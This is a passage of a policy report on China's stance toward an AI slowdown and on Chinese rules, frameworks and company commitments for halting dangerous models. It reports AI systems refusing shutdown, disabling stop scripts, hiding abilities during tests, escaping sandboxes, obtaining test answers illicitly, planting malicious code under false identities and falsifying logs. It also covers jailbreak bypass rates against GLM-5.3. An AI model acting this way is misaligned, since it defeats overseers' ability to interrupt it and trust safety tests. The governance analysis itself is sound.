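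One reply is that the United States could bargain with the controls. Peter Salib, an American law professor, accepts in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) that Beijing will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should use the threat of throttling China's progress to obtain a slowdown that binds both countries. This offer is more coherent than the one in Amodei's essay, though Beijing could easily take the threat as further proof that the United States is trying to contain it.

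A Chinese-language Global Times commentary, which Beijing Daily reposted, came closer to conceding that a slowdown might have some merit. 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), whose title accuses America's "tech right" of targeting Chinese AI with a Cold War script, opens by saying the proposal looks like 反内卷 ("against involution"). Chinese officials use this phrase approvingly for efforts to stop companies from ruining one another through excessive competition. The commentator called the appearance a disguise, but the choice of words suggests that Beijing might have viewed a slowdown more favorably without the chip controls.

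By 16 September the paper had made the same accusation against Amodei's American opponents. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported Chinese experts as saying that both camps wanted to contain China. The experts called for more coordination between the major economies but did not say whether this could include a joint slowdown.

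A week later, the Shanghai financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经) argued outright against braking in *一财社论：科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), an editorial on how to define AI safety. Yicai compares fear of losing control of AI to early fears of steam engines and cars, and argues that people should drive further into the unknown rather than stop or brake (止步刹车). It sees ownership of personal data and responsibility for what AI agents do as more practical safety problems. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's call. No Chinese official is on record as saying anything so blunt about a slowdown.

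### The state security minister's six risks

On 13 September, the day between Amodei's essay and Guo's remarks, the magazine China Cyberspace published an article by Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. The two warnings made a neat pair for reporters, but Chen was almost certainly not replying to Amodei. A minister's article takes longer than a day to write and approve, and 财新网's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), a report by the news site Caixin, ties it to the national security goals of China's new five-year plan. Chen listed six risks, which 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, sets out:

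1. Political security. Hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and threaten the political system and its ideology.
2. Cyberattacks. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that finding and exploiting software flaws was becoming an industrial process.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies can use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign AI products.
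4. Technological monopoly. Certain countries invoke "national security" to restrict exports and keep others from catching up.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions create harms that existing law does not cover well.
6. War. Armies that can sense, decide and strike more precisely with AI will hold the initiative.

None of the six risks on the list is that an AI system might escape its makers' control, a danger Xi himself had raised in July. Five of them come mainly from people and governments, usually foreign ones, and the other, fifth on the list, comes from badly governed technology. The list suggests that officials who discuss AI "security risks" may have something quite different in mind from Amodei. It does not prove that the leadership ignores loss of control, since a minister of state security would naturally think first of foreign enemies.

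Chen's second and fourth risks also give Beijing conflicting interests. If American models threaten China's power grids and banks, Beijing has a strong interest in American companies slowing down. But the chip controls that Amodei wanted alongside the slowdown are the fourth risk on the same list. Chen wanted China to seize the initiative in AI while holding to a "bottom line" (底线), and to speed up building a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, but he did not propose slowing anything.

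### What Trump and Xi agreed

Governments had been discussing AI before Amodei's call. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two sides talked about working together on shared safety standards but signed nothing. According to the American trade representative, chip export controls did not come up (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Beijing's complaint about those controls is more complicated than Chinese officials suggest. Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy as many as 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes looser controls as one of Xi's main requests that month. Beijing seems to want the right to buy American chips while steering its companies towards Chinese ones, even if this slows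 those companies down for now.

The Trump administration and Beijing held their first dialogue on AI in the week of 21 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the dialogue on 24 September and called it the first between the two countries, although their officials had already met on the subject in Geneva in 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, for example, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident. Notification alone would not oblige the company to shut the agents down or stop training their successors.

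A day earlier, Amodei had asked the UN Security Council for a similar alert system, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and ways for governments to verify each other's promises. At the same meeting, Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned against letting safety measures become "instruments of denial of technology". Other governments evidently shared Beijing's objection to Amodei's plan.

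Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that AI must stay under human control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) also quotes the Chinese account of Trump's remarks, in which he said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

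Trump described the meeting quite differently in a post a few hours before it began. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." The post referred to "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general, not superintelligence as the 2025 statement uses the term. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) read the post as opposition to guardrails, and Xi's public remark that AI should be "always under human control" as a sign that he was somewhat open to setting boundaries. The two leaders' remarks do differ, but Xi had been using the phrase since at least July without attaching any rule to it. A government could say the same without restricting its companies at all, so Xi's remark does not disprove Trump's claim about China's position.

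After the summit, the United States announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The passages Stan quotes from the Chinese account include the dialogue but not the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again wanted AI under human control. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump also said the two had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. The Chinese account went no further than saying AI should be "always under human control".

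Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Beijing has not confirmed it, so it remains an American official's account of a private conversation. Bessent may have been interpreting Xi's phrase, which is broad enough to cover military decisions.

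| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, September | Proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security | Confirmed that a first AI dialogue had taken place |
| White House, September | Trump wants AI left "exactly where it is"; officials announce a dialogue and an incident channel | Continue the dialogue, prevent misuse, keep AI under human control |
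| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", without details; Bessent adds human involvement in military decisions | Keep AI "always under human control" |

No public account of these meetings mentions a halt, a capability threshold or a limit on the pace of development. The shared safety standards discussed in May could have led to thresholds, and "joint guardrails" is vague enough to cover almost any measure. The most concrete result is the incident channel, which would be used only after something had gone wrong. Officials may have discussed more in private, but neither government had an obvious reason to propose a limit. Trump opposed one, and two days before the White House summit he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

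No American government has offered China a slowdown that would bind both countries, so nobody outside Beijing knows how Xi would answer one. Beijing's reply in September is limited evidence, because Guo was answering a question about an essay by Amodei, a company executive, at a time when the American president opposed slowing down. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation, but it is also a private citizen's proposal.

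### A warning from a state institute

Singer thought Beijing's reaction in September probably reflected its rivalry with Washington and was not a permanent position. He thought it might change once Chinese companies saw more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Six weeks later, the state press published related evidence in an article by Hu Naying, a deputy department head at the AI institute of CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy.

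In *AI越界警示*, a warning about AI overstepping its bounds published on Xinhua's website (新华网) on 28 October 2026, Hu describes models that broke out of their assigned tasks during tests. Some obtained the answers to a test through outside channels. Others suspected that their target was a real system but carried on. One kind of agent used false identities to push malicious code into a real open-source project, then altered its activity records when people questioned it. CAICT ran its own tests to reproduce such behaviour and found that, under certain conditions, some leading models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu does not say whether any of the models were Chinese.

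These are much the same behaviours that had alarmed Amodei, but Hu's conclusions are calmer. She writes that the incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control, and that some testers had turned off the safeguards that protect ordinary users. But she thinks there is limited time to act before the risks spread, and that telling a model not to exceed its authority is no substitute for restricting its access.

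Hu does not call for a slowdown. She wants regulators to manage models according to their capabilities and potential harm, and to make clear who is responsible for safety during high-risk training and testing. She also wants highly autonomous models to be tested independently before release, and again after a major update or when they receive new tools or permissions. When she discusses stopping AI, she mostly means stopping systems that are already running. She says people should be able to interrupt an agent's task and withdraw its permissions, and the agent itself should recognise when to stop.

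This is closer to a capability trigger than anything Guo, Chen or Xi said that autumn, although Hu's signed article does not bind the government. A developer whose model failed a test would fix and retest it. Hu does not say whether the developer would have to withhold the model in the meantime.

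## Do China's own laws and standards say when AI must be stopped?

No Chinese law or standard requires developers to stop training a model, or to withhold it, once it reaches a specified capability. Developers must pass a check before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the check mainly covers the chatbot's answers on politics and other sensitive subjects. The measures closest to a capability threshold are in voluntary guidance.

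### Registration before public release

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in 2023. Under Article 17, any model that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before its provider registers it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, providers must show that the model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate and is reasonably transparent and reliable. Regulators can keep a service from launching by refusing to register it. Article 21 also lets them suspend a running service if its provider has broken the rules and won't correct the problem.

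The Measures cover services for the public, so a company that trains a model and keeps it for its own researchers doesn't have to register it, however capable it is.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, gives the details of the assessment. It took effect in November 2025. The standard is voluntary, but regulators use it when they register models, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting the overthrow of the socialist system or spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

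To test a model, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and samples the answers. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must not refuse. The second set includes some questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

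A model that scores 89 percent fails, so Chinese regulators already use numerical thresholds. But this threshold applies to how often a model gives bad answers, while a capability trigger depends on the most harmful thing the model can do. A model could give usable instructions for making a pathogen in ten of its 2,000 answers and still pass this part of the assessment if the other 1,990 were harmless.

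The 31 risks do not include helping people make weapons of mass destruction or escaping human control. A regulator could perhaps treat weapons instructions as a danger to national security, which is on the list. In a February 2024 forerunner of the standard, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, and mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. None of these examples is on the final list. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which has contributors from Tsinghua and Fudan universities, proposes making registration depend on tests for such abilities and on the developer's plan for responding to them. Registration would then work as a capability trigger for public release.

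The standard does regulate training data. Developers may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". Chinese officials are therefore willing to regulate training, though so far they have restricted the data and not the abilities that result. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

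### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Catastrophe features much more prominently in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 in September 2025. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls the framework a "technical document". The framework is guidance, so nobody can order a stop under it.

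*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) is the fullest account in English. Version 2.0 contains a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here, "loss of control" means that terrorists might obtain the knowledge from a model. The suggested remedy is to leave sensitive material out of the training data, which would keep a model from developing some dangerous abilities but would not help once it had them.

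Version 2.0 deals separately with AI that escapes human control. An appendix advises developers to build in human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations" it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". This is the closest Chinese guidance comes to Ambassador Zhang's stop button. It has a similar weakness, because "extreme situations" could mean almost anything and no rule requires developers to build circuit breakers.

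The framework also has a grading system that could become a trigger for stopping AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project, lists five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious". The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, but also on where and how widely people use it, so a model that could help make a pathogen but had no users yet might get a lower grade than a mediocre system running a power grid. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

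TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, the same day that Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering". In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and that its pace and direction might go beyond what humans can foresee and control, but asks only for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕). Amodei had given much the same reason for a slowdown in an essay two days earlier. TC260 must have drafted the passage well before his essay, which makes it better evidence of what Chinese experts think than anything written in reply to him.

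Version 3.0 also describes models that refused to shut down and disabled the script meant to stop them. Others detected that they were being tested and hid their capabilities, or broke out of the test environment into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust. Both are serious problems for a capability trigger, which fails if a model can hide the capability that would set it off.

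TC260's governance principles include "actively" studying common rules for catastrophic AI risks, so the committee evidently doesn't think such rules exist yet. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published by the state radio broadcaster's website 央广网, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, one of the drafting bodies, says companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should make spot checks. Li did not say what would happen to a model that failed.

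Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 of the framework is not compulsory, but that regulators can measure companies against it (reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). In practice, a company that ignored the framework would break no law, but it might have a harder time at its next registration.

### The Cybersecurity Law and emergency plans

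The Cybersecurity Law has more legal force than any of these texts. The national legislature amended it in October 2025 to add an article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight*, the article provides state support for AI research, algorithms and data infrastructure, and strengthens ethical oversight and risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says it creates no new binding obligations for developers. The article commits the state to monitoring risks but does not set a level of risk at which anyone has to act.

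The amendment also raised fines for companies that neglect their cybersecurity duties, as Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes. Those fines would not apply to a developer just because its model was dangerously capable.

In February 2025, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as subjects for "mass monitoring and prevention". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* treats this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. One item on a list is weak evidence for that, though TC260's frameworks make the inference more plausible.

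TC260 followed in September 2025 with emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, the same phases China uses for natural disasters. They too are recommendations, and Concordia AI notes that they do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. Like the emergency measures in the Action Plan, they would mostly apply too late to trigger a halt.

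In early 2026, China's central regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. Chinese companies and local governments had quickly adopted the agent, and the computer emergency response centre had warned that it could misread a user's instructions and delete emails or core production data. The regulators acted without a new AI law, so officials can halt the use of a system without one. But they were responding to a familiar kind of risk, in organisations that the state already controls.

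### A general AI law

A general AI law could include a trigger for stopping AI, and the State Council put such a law on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the work had stalled by October 2025 and that officials were adding AI provisions to existing laws instead. The compliance website ComplianceHub lists AI legislation on the State Council's 2026 agenda, but the earlier plans show that being on the agenda may not lead to a law. Xi asked for AI laws in his July speech, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was reporting on drafts by experts in October, but no law had resulted by then.

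China did not issue binding standards for the most capable models either. However, in February 2026 the state-backed CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A regulator could base a release rule on such tests, but the benchmark does not require anyone to act on a bad score.

Some official advisers doubt the matter is urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker said safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. The warnings in Framework 3.0 suggest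 that concern has grown since then, at least among the experts who write standards.

### A dangerous model from training to release

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that behaves more safely when it detects a test. The table covers this case stage by stage.

| Stage | What the rules require or advise | What an official could do |
|---|---|---|
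| Training | Filter out illegal content; guidance also advises leaving out weapons data | Object to the data; the company needs no permission to start |
| Testing inside the company | No required test for help with pathogens | Nothing, unless the company reports what it finds |
| Use by the company's own staff | The Interim Measures do not apply | Ask the company to stop, without a specific AI rule to rely on |
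| Launch as a public chatbot | Registration and a security assessment | Refuse to register it |
| Publication of the weights | Guidance warns about misuse; the place of registration is less clear | Put pressure on the company, or perhaps use export controls |
| Public use | Monitoring and emergency plans | Suspend the service or restrict who may use the model |

The CAC's power is clearest when the chatbot launches, but whether it would use that power depends on what it knows. The 2,000 questions might not include a good one about pathogens, and even if they did, the model might hide its ability. An official who learned of the danger some other way could still refuse registration, because the Interim Measures give officials wide discretion.

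Publishing the weights is harder to control. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, which does not clearly cover a company that posts files to download. In Framework 3.0, TC260 notes that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. By late October 2026, China had introduced export controls on AI, but Concordia AI described them as "not the end of open weight". If officials discovered the pathogen problem a week after publication, closing the company's chatbot would leave the downloaded copies in use.

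Chinese companies would probably obey an informal request from the CAC at any of these stages, even where no rule backed it. The state therefore has more practical power to stop a model than the table suggests. Foreign governments can't easily predict when China would use this power, because it has published no threshold for doing so.

### The drive to spread AI

Any official who wanted to stop a leading model would be working against one of the government's main economic policies. In August 2025, the State Council published its "AI+" plan to spread AI throughout society. The plan aims for adoption of AI agents and other new AI products to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes the intended result as a "flywheel" in which new technology leads to new uses, which in turn encourage more new technology, and adds that the flywheel needs a "safety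 core".

The Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan also favour using AI throughout industry and public services. They include better AI laws and ethical rules, but no limit on what models may be able to do. Framework 3.0 calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same sentence that mentions catastrophic risks. TC260 wants regulators to use "sandboxes", controlled trials in which companies can make mistakes and correct them. Sandboxes are less suitable for a model whose first serious mistake might be irreversible than for a faulty customer-service agent, which a company can fix and try again.

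Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that Beijing still gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, and that it hoped technical standards and testing would make heavier regulation unnecessary. The government has since published sharper warnings but kept the same approach. Wide adoption could eventually give officials more reason to want a trigger for stopping AI, because a failure would affect more hospitals, factories and government offices. It would also make stopping a model more disruptive, especially one that those organisations depended on.

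## What have Chinese AI companies promised?

No Chinese law requires developers to hold back a dangerous model, so any duty to do so has to come from their own promises. Most of China's large AI companies have signed voluntary safety commitments, but these do not mention stopping. A few have also signed international commitments that mention it.

### Six promises, then seven

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA)'s *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, had brought the companies together through the alliance. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, now known outside China as Z.AI. ByteDance appears only through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The English list also includes "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name.

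The companies made six promises:

1. Organisation. Appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines", take suitable precautions with open-source projects, and manage risks from development through to use.
2. Testing. Have red teams, testers who play the part of attackers, try out models before each release or update. With large models, the priorities are reasoning, decision-making and reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law.
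3. Data. Watch for poisoned training data, encrypt business data, and keep models from leaking trade secrets or users' files.
4. Infrastructure. Test computer systems for weaknesses and prepare an emergency procedure that makes clear who is responsible for what.
5. Transparency. Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry.
6. Research. Study safety at the frontier, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and publish the findings.

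CAICT presented a revised version at WAIC in July 2025 under the name of CnAISDA, the network that represents China in international safety discussions. According to Concordia AI, the first five promises stayed the same and five companies joined: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is known mainly for building the most capable models.

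The sixth promise changed the most. Signatories now promise to study how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse "in high-risk scenarios". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reads this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, such as help with weapons. Concordia AI sees slightly more focus on frontier safety, but notes that the drafters did not define the risks and removed the mention of agents and robots. The revision is stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control, because the same cut removed the words "uncontrollable elements", the only reference in the commitments to AI that people might fail to control.

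Under the new seventh promise, companies promise to join international discussions and share what they have learned about finding, assessing and preventing risks. They also promise to provide public education and training to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. A company could use these exchanges to warn foreign developers about a dangerous ability it had found, but it has not promised to report anything in particular.

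It is hard to tell whether the companies keep these promises. CAICT began collecting examples of how they carry them out in March 2025, and its website lists 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these fairly generic, with little detail about any one company. CAICT has said it will follow up through disclosure, testing and verification. The commitments specify no auditor or penalty, although signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders".

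As of July 2025, neither Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, nor StepFun was on either list of signatories, although one of StepFun's founders signed a scientists' statement on AI risk that month. DeepSeek's position is less clear. AI Frontiers described it as "conspicuously absent" from the second round, but Concordia AI reports that the five newcomers joined the original 17, which would include DeepSeek. DeepSeek's name may have stayed on the website even though the company took no part in the relaunch.

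None of the seven promises requires a company to stop. A company keeps the second promise just by running red-team tests, even if they show that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Its "risk baselines" could rule out releasing such a model, but each company sets its own baselines and has not promised to publish them. The Chinese text describes baselines that "fit actual needs" (符合实际需求), so a company under commercial pressure could choose lenient ones.

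### The Seoul commitments

Companies made the stronger promise in May 2024, at an AI summit that Britain and South Korea held in Seoul. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to work towards three outcomes on the safety of the most advanced models. They would publish a safety framework explaining how they assess risks and at what point a severe risk becomes "intolerable". If they could not keep the risk below that point, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in MLex, 2025).

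This is a capability trigger, or very close to one, and it covers training as well as release. Its weakness is that each company chooses its own threshold, so if two signatories tested equally dangerous models, one could stop and the other continue without either violating the commitment.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced 16 signatories, of which Zhipu was the only Chinese company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and that their absence did not necessarily mean they weren't interested. By February 2025 more had joined, including MiniMax, a developer backed by Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu and MiniMax have therefore made both sets of promises, though only one set includes a promise to stop.

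Signatories were supposed to have their frameworks ready for the Paris summit that month. AI Frontiers found later in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Outsiders can't check whether a company has reached a threshold it hasn't published, so the promise to stop depended on the company's own judgement.

Z.AI came closer in November 2026, when its staff and Concordia AI published Tse and colleagues' risk framework for open-weight models. The framework includes conditions under which a developer should suspend a release. But it makes recommendations for the whole field and doesn't commit Z.AI to applying them to each of its own models. It also focuses on whether to release a model and barely covers whether to build one.

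### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI as a model for other developers to adopt. The framework includes the thresholds that the companies had failed to publish.

It grew out of an idea that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had presented a year earlier as the "45-degree law". On a graph of safety against capability, a developer that improved both equally would follow a 45-degree line. A developer that fell below the line could slow its capability work or speed up its safety work, and Zhou has mostly emphasised the latter. At WAIC he proposed five levels of AI, each with its own safety standards. A level-four system would outperform 99 percent of human experts in many fields, which is not far from superintelligence. Zhou said such a system should be able to reflect on its own safety as it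 evolves, and did not suggest that nobody should build it. Huo Fupeng, the planning official who confirmed Beijing's support for CnAISDA, praised the 45-degree law at the same conference.

The framework does allow for stopping. It defines its red lines as outcomes, such as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Developers test for this one with question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which measures hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which measures skill at laboratory research. The results place a model in one of three zones:

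- In the green zone, the developer may release it as usual and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and has to control who uses the model and how.
- In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

The framework assigns a model to a zone based on its abilities, where people will use it, and who might cause harm with it. A model that can plan the steps for growing a virus is less dangerous on a hospital's closed network than as a free download. This approach is sensible, but a company could avoid the red zone by promising tighter access, even when a rule based only on abilities would have stopped it.

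The obligation to stop also applies at the line that is harder to measure. A set of test questions can show that a model knows a lot about pathogens, which is an early warning. Showing that the model has made a biological attack easier requires judging what terrorists could do without it, and experts could easily disagree about that.

### The test of 18 models

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes how the laboratory tested 18 models against its lines. Eight were open models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the other ten came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The researchers first measured general ability with 12 standard benchmarks, then ran 11 experiments across seven areas of risk. They finished on 10 July 2025.

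| Risk area | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Break into servers to find a hidden "flag"; turn a software flaw into a working attack | All below the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Find mistakes in laboratory procedures; answer questions about hazardous substances | Yellow zone could not be ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most in the yellow zone |
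| Deception and scheming | Stay honest under pressure; avoid underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Develop AI without secretly pursuing a different goal | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copy themselves to another machine without human help | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Work with other agents to defraud people in a simulated social system | No zone assigned |

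No model crossed a red line, so the framework did not recommend stopping any of them. It recommended stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for most, because of how persuasive they were. Thirteen of the 18 were open models, which people could already download and use without such controls. The laboratory had no authority over the companies that had published them.

For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and wanted more detailed study before drawing a firmer conclusion. Inconclusive results like this will be common, and a system of triggers depends heavily on how developers respond to them. A cautious developer would treat such a model as yellow until someone showed otherwise. The researchers also noticed that newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

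*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an update published in February 2026, focused on five risk areas. For cyberattacks, the laboratory added 17 harder scenarios and a method in which AI attackers and defenders compete, so that the defenders learn to patch weaknesses automatically. Version 2.0 of the framework itself followed in July and set red lines for cyberattacks, biology, chemical safety, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

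According to Tse and colleagues, Version 2.0's safeguards for the yellow zone include checking users' identities, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and supervising where people use it. All of these still depend on developers controlling access to the model by keeping it on their own computers. The open-weight framework was meant to address this limitation, but Z.AI had already had to deal with the problem by the time the framework appeared.

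### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI introduced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights. The company said it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed no Chinese developer had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release.

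Z.AI's own scores help explain the concern. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from its predecessor's 24.4, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, it scored 84.5, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both at exploiting them. Z.AI acknowledged in the model's documentation that these abilities had emerged faster than it expected.

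Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then gave more people access through its own servers, and published the weights on 28 August. This was a small capability trigger in practice, since a dangerous ability led a Chinese company to delay a release. But the delay lasted two weeks and applied only to publication.

Outside tests over the next two months raised doubts about how much the delay had achieved:

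- On 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.
- On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models.
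- In late October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, its best result for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor whose chief executive had called for tighter controls on Chinese AI earlier that month. The bypass rates they reported therefore deserve some caution, but the other two tests support their findings on the model's abilities. They also acknowledged that defenders could use the model to secure their own systems.

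The bypass rates may matter less than they seem to, because people can remove an open model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They conclude that developers should judge an open model by the most harm a well-funded attacker could do with it once every safeguard is gone. By this standard, better safeguards would have made little difference to whether GLM-5.3 was safe to publish. The two weeks were still useful if the security partners used them to find and fix flaws before criminals had the model.

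Running such a large model also requires expensive hardware, which keeps out many amateurs. But a criminal group with enough money could remove the safeguards once and offer the altered model to everyone else.

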